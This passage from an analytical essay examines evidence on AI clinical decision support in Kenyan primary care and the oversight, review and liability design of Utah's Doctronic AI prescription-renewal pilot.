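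Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The system now runs the check as soon as the clinician leaves the relevant field in the record. Penda also had to relax the threshold for red warnings about incomplete histories because the system was issuing too many of them.

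One advantage of having the AI check the clinician's answer is that the clinician has to think first. If the AI misses something, the patient usually gets the care they would have had anyway, unless a green tick stops the clinician from reconsidering. But the AI may be less independent than it looks, and if it follows the clinician's reasoning, it may repeat the clinician's mistake. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had seen the clinician's answer (29 cases checked from each group).

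The safety evidence comes from an earlier version, which clinicians opened by clicking a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of that version's responses from 2024 and found hallucinated content in 50 (3.4%). In one, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

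The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. At least 65 of these contained no hallucination, so a clinic that counted only invented content would have missed most of the potentially harmful advice. Clinicians adopted the advice fully or partly in 67 cases and ignored it in 48 (42%). Follow-up found no patients harmed by it. The tool also reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases, but that is a modest benefit compared with 67 cases of adopted bad advice.

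The redesigned version seems to have done better. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. Independent physicians who rated the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Several of the researchers work for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model. The raters also saw only the documentation, so clinicians who wrote fuller notes might have appeared to give better care.

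A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and compared outcomes for 9,347 of their patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

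The diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes were again better with AI. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* uses this trial to respond to the *JAMA* essay, arguing that the process of care improved but the outcome did not. Ranji is right that better scores on a task do not guarantee healthier patients. However, the trial does not rule out a small benefit, which could easily have gone undetected because treatment seldom failed in either group.

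The trial also contains the best evidence from real clinics that a human veto can have a downside. Experts reviewed 1,000 responses linked to red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases. However, they rated 42 responses as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a system acting without clinician review would have carried out all 42.

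### What the accuracy scores leave out

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) points out that most studies favouring AI over doctors use written cases. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the cases already included the history, examination findings and test results. The *JAMA* essay compares medicine with chess, where AI alone now beats teams of humans and AI, but a chess program starts with the full position. In medicine, somebody has to find out what is wrong with a patient before an AI can reason about it.

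The objection is weaker for taking a history. Google's AMIE interviewed simulated patients, and physician raters judged it favourably for eliciting the patients' complaints in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the physicians who did the same task. The objection is still strong for anything that requires touch or direct observation. A system that converses by text cannot feel that a patient's abdomen is rigid, and the patient may not know that this matters.

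An AI that is more accurate on average can also make more of the rare errors that cause severe harm. Suppose an AI gets 200 of 10,000 cases wrong and doctors get 500 wrong. If 20 of the AI's errors and five of the doctors' cause serious harm, the AI seriously harms four times as many patients despite being more accurate. The AI could as easily make fewer of these serious errors than doctors, and few studies are large enough to show which is true. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 hospitalisations and deaths in total, and the researchers cite simulations suggesting that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

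A different reply, made by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, is that even a perfect diagnosis leaves a decision to make. Both worked on the trial by Goh and colleagues. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept, and that this has no single correct answer. An 84-year-old with an irregular heartbeat may reasonably refuse a blood thinner that the guideline recommends, because she falls often and fears a bleed more than a stroke.

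Somebody must answer for departing from the guideline, and Parsons and Rodman consider this the clinician's lasting role. They argue that a person who is accountable for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. This claim about behaviour is plausible, but a trial could test it. An AI might also help the 84-year-old think through her preferences, perhaps giving her more time than a doctor who has ten minutes.

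Parsons and Rodman's argument gives little support to routine sign-off. They hold that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome, so a doctor who approves an AI's plan in a few seconds does not own that decision. A hospital could accept this view, let an AI read the normal X-rays, and use the time saved to talk with patients about treatment.

### Where each side has the better evidence

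| Task | Arrangement with the better support | Main weakness of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading screening mammograms | One radiologist with AI for most women, two for the highest risk | No large trial has relied on AI alone |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | AI alone, with specialists examining those it refers | Results depend on patients attending the follow-up |
| Reporting normal chest X-rays | Unsettled; AI alone with audits is a plausible design | Little public evidence on missed disease |
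| Diagnosing from a written case | AI alone, or a clinician using a well-designed system | Few cases, older models and no real patients |
| Treating patients in primary care | A clinician who decides, with AI as a check | Better notes, but no proven gain in health |
| Choosing among treatments with a patient | A clinician who knows the patient | Mostly argument, with few direct comparisons |

AI does best without case-by-case review on tasks with a narrow question and an answer that someone can later verify. Adjusting insulin is one such task, because the next blood sugar reading soon shows whether the dose was wrong. Much of primary care does not fit this description, because a patient may arrive with three complaints and mention the important one only when leaving.

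## A worked case: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Renewing a prescription for a long-term illness falls between adjusting insulin and general primary care, because the question is narrow (should this patient keep taking this drug?) but a wrong answer may go unnoticed for months. In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system make this decision, in a pilot with the company Doctronic. The state allowed the pilot through a "regulatory sandbox", in which officials waive particular rules so that a company can test a product.

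The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system compares it with data from Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If there is a newer prescription, for instance with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
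3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working.
4. If it judges a renewal appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI. Complex or contradictory cases go to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

The service costs $4 per renewal and covers about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) lists painkillers among the exclusions, but the contract allows common ones such as ibuprofen and naproxen.

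### Three phases

The pilot is meant to move through all three models of oversight.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians do | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Approval |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Review every decision afterwards | Log review |
| Three | Everyone after that | Take escalated cases; review 5–10% of renewals each month | Escalation, with log review of a sample |

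Published accounts disagree about what the 250 refers to. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says patients, while MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* says prescriptions in each class of medicine. The contract refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", so it means patients in total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a count per class would require at least 2,250 reviews before Phase Two. The state can still change the requirement by amending the plan in writing.

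After reaching 250, Doctronic must still demonstrate consistent safety before Phase Two can start, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot was still in Phase One in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

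The contract lasts 12 months from its signing in October 2025, not from the launch, so its first term ended in October 2026. It allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as available on 19 November, so the state has presumably granted the extension.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that review, a patient could remain on an outdated treatment for months or years.

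The state refused the next day. It said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, that it received monthly reports and could cancel the pilot, and that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. The board is advisory, so it could not stop the pilot itself.

The physician's review before dispensing is a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension but a poor one to the board's wider objection, because Phases Two and Three remove that review. In its letter, the state also promises that review in Phase Two will take place "soon after" a prescription is issued, but the contract requires only "retrospective review" and sets no deadline. If a physician finds a mistake after six weeks, a patient with a 90-day supply may already have taken almost half of it.

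### What the first results show

In the state's five-month results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic's own physicians conducted the reviews behind the five-month data, and the state has since begun an independent review.

Two rates of agreement between the AI and physicians have been reported, 91% and 97%. Nonalgorithmic attributes the 97% to the company. The rates could both be correct if they cover different sets of decisions. For example, physicians may have agreed with 97% of the renewals the AI recommended and 91% of all its decisions, including escalations. In 1,000 cases, they would then have rejected about 22 of the 720 recommended renewals and considered about 68 of the 280 escalations unnecessary.

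That breakdown is a guess, but the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, similarly describes the system as generally overcautious. An unnecessary escalation takes up a physician's time and makes the patient wait, while a wrong renewal can injure the patient. The contract requires Doctronic to report agreement on approvals and denials separately, and those figures would be more useful than either total.

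Data covering a longer period make the 72% harder to interpret. Doctronic reported the figures to the state, the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the Utah radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter.

The most likely explanation is that the 72% counts only requests that reached a clinical decision. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of those, fewer than 600 completed renewals would mean fewer than about 830 decisions. Roughly 1,500 requests would then have ended earlier, perhaps because the drug was not on the list, the label did not match or the patient gave up. Agreement rates do not show how those people got their medicine.

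In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. That is more than 2% if all the reviewed cases were among those the AI completed. The company reports no adverse events, which is consistent with these disagreements because in Phase One a physician can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, but the state concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the risk to typical users.

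Less is known about the benefits. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported only anecdotes, such as patients valuing a service that works at night and in several languages. It scheduled most measurements of benefit for the later phases.

### Who reviews, and what they look for

The contract requires the reviewers to judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for interactions, and how good its questions and reasoning about symptoms were. They must also hold a Utah licence.

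The contract does not require the reviewers to be independent of Doctronic, even though each disagreement they record weakens the company's case for moving to the next phase. Their agreement with the AI would be more informative if they reached their own decision before seeing the AI's, but the contract doesn't require that either.

The state's review uses ten volunteer clinicians, which reduces the conflict of interest. But they may have little time for the work, and they started months after the launch. In October, the state added outside evaluators and new pilots in areas such as acne care (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

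A larger omission is that the contract sets no minimum for the rates Doctronic must measure. Utah's later pilot with another company, Legion, covers some psychiatric prescriptions and is stricter. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 requests and then 99% in the next 1,000. Neither 91% nor 97% would be enough. Legion's drugs may justify a higher standard, but Doctronic's list also includes antidepressants, and even a lower standard set in advance would be better than one that officials choose after seeing the results.

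### What the AI can see

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A full health record would also show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and doctors' notes. Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that public materials do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

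The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered the problem in its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office concedes that past records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but argues that ordinary renewals often involve no more information than the pilot's. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies routinely renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen.

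The memorandum compares three policies:

- **A requirement.** The AI could renew a drug only if it could retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- **A recommendation.** Doctronic would encourage patients to do one or the other, and record why those who declined did so.
- **No change.**

The state chose to recommend the free appointment rather than require it, mainly to preserve access. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This overstates how much a requirement would reduce access, because people without a provider could still take the appointment. Only those who refused it or could not attend would lose the service.

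The state also reasons that it has already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the contract's list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug whose safe use depends on blood tests, and metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself describes a kidney test as relevant.

The memorandum's proposals for riskier drugs are more convincing. They would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and require screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Patients on blood thinners would also need current laboratory values on file and a physician visit at about 90 days. Someone has to obtain those laboratory values, so the "recommendation" would be close to a requirement for these drugs. The state's presentation lists one removed drug and improved record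 requirements among the changes to the pilot.

Missing records also limit what the physicians' review can show. A man whose kidneys have begun to fail without his knowing it might answer every question honestly and ask for more metformin. The AI recommends renewal, and a reviewing physician who has only the same answers and dispensing history will probably agree, as will a second physician. The state reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible test of whether the AI reasons like a doctor, but the AI and both physicians can agree and still be wrong about this man. The American College of Physicians (2026) told the licensing board in June that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe to use independently.

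The contract sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum workload. The service completed a few hundred renewals in nine months, so time was probably not the main constraint. It could become one in Phase Two if the service grows.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

The contract protects the physician from some of the blame that usually falls on reviewers. The licensing division agrees not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the physician relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient. This is fair to someone who may never have seen the case, but it also means that a prescription can name a physician whom the division will not hold responsible for it.

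Patients keep their legal right to seek compensation from Doctronic, but the company's terms of service could make that right much less valuable in practice. In its memorandum, the state objected to a clause saying that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to another that limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient who used only this service would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the limit above $200.

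The state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the damages cap for renewals. Its presentation lists updated terms to "clarify liability". But in August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration, so the update may have come later or left those clauses in place. They also note that the contract frees the company from the usual duty to keep patients' medical records and make them available. A patient trying to prove that the AI failed to act on a warning sign might need that record. The contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point but does not require it to give the patient a copy.

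Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, which makes it more likely that the company can pay a large claim. But an insurer generally pays only what its customer owes, so if a court enforced a $200 cap, even a policy worth millions would help the patient little. The policy also might not cover renewals that no physician saw before the patient took the drug.

The power to fix the system is clearer. The state can end the contract at any time and for any reason, and Doctronic must report complaints and any adverse outcomes it learns of. But it may not learn of many adverse outcomes. For example, a patient who bleeds after taking a renewed blood thinner will go to a hospital, which may not know that an AI renewed the prescription.

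### When no physician responds

The contract lets patients, pharmacists and the AI call for a physician, but it does not specify what happens if no physician responds. It sets no deadline for a response, names no backup contact, and has no safe default for a patient whose tablets are running out.

According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, licensed physicians are available around the clock. This does not guarantee a response within a known time, and demand could grow quickly. If 10,000 requests a month reached a clinical decision and the AI escalated 28% of them, physicians would receive about 93 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is almost eight hours of work, and the cases will not arrive evenly.

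Some patients never reach a physician. If the system cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, the contract requires it to apologise and provide an email address for technical support, which is little help to someone about to run out of medication.

Utah already has part of a solution. According to the state's memorandum, a pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is taking and the pharmacy has on file, without the prescriber's permission. The refill can cover 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The contract could require Doctronic to direct patients to this service whenever a physician does not answer in time.

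This would work well for a cholesterol drug with a smudged label, but not for every escalated case. If a woman taking apixaban reports unusual bruising, another 30 days of tablets could worsen a bleed, but stopping them could lead to a stroke. She needs to speak to a clinician quickly. If Doctronic's physician does not respond, her case should go to an on-call pharmacist or urgent care.

The pilot's planned measurements could miss this problem. In Phase Three, Doctronic will measure the time from a patient's request to the prescription's arrival at the pharmacy. If nobody answers a request, no prescription arrives, so the request could drop out of the average and make the service look faster. The state would need to count unanswered requests separately, as well as the patients who ran out of medicine while they waited.

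### What 250 patients can and cannot show

Reviewing 250 patients is a good way to find common faults. A fault that affects 5% of patients will almost certainly appear, probably about 12 times. If a fault affects one in 1,000, there is only a 22% chance that any of the 250 will have it. If physicians found no errors at all, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three.

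The number is much smaller for any particular drug. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients taking one drug each would average 1.3 patients per drug. Common drugs will have more, and many will have none. If ten of the patients take blood thinners and all ten renewals are sound, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Requiring 250 patients per class would have made differences between classes much easier to detect, but it would have taken much longer.

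Passing Legion's 98% test would not remove the uncertainty either. If physicians agreed with the AI in 243 of 250 cases, or 97%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 94% to 99%. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing by luck. The next 1,000 patients will narrow the range considerably, but by then physicians will see each decision only after the AI has made it.

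Doctronic plans to update the AI regularly and train it further on clinical outcomes, but the contract does not require the company to repeat Phase One after a major update. The AI that renews prescriptions on its own could therefore differ from the one that physicians checked.

Evidence from before the launch does little to fill these gaps. Doctronic's application cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's two co-founders are among the study's authors. The study also tested the AI on new complaints, not on deciding whether patients should stay on drugs they already took.

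Phase One also cannot show whether the AI's renewals are safer or more dangerous than the ones they would replace, because the pilot has no comparison group. The state may be right that a busy doctor clearing a queue of requests misses just as much. It could test this by having independent physicians judge a random sample of renewals from Doctronic and from ordinary clinics, using the full health record but without knowing who or what approved them. They would also need to follow the patients for several months, since a drug that was safe to renew may cause harm later.
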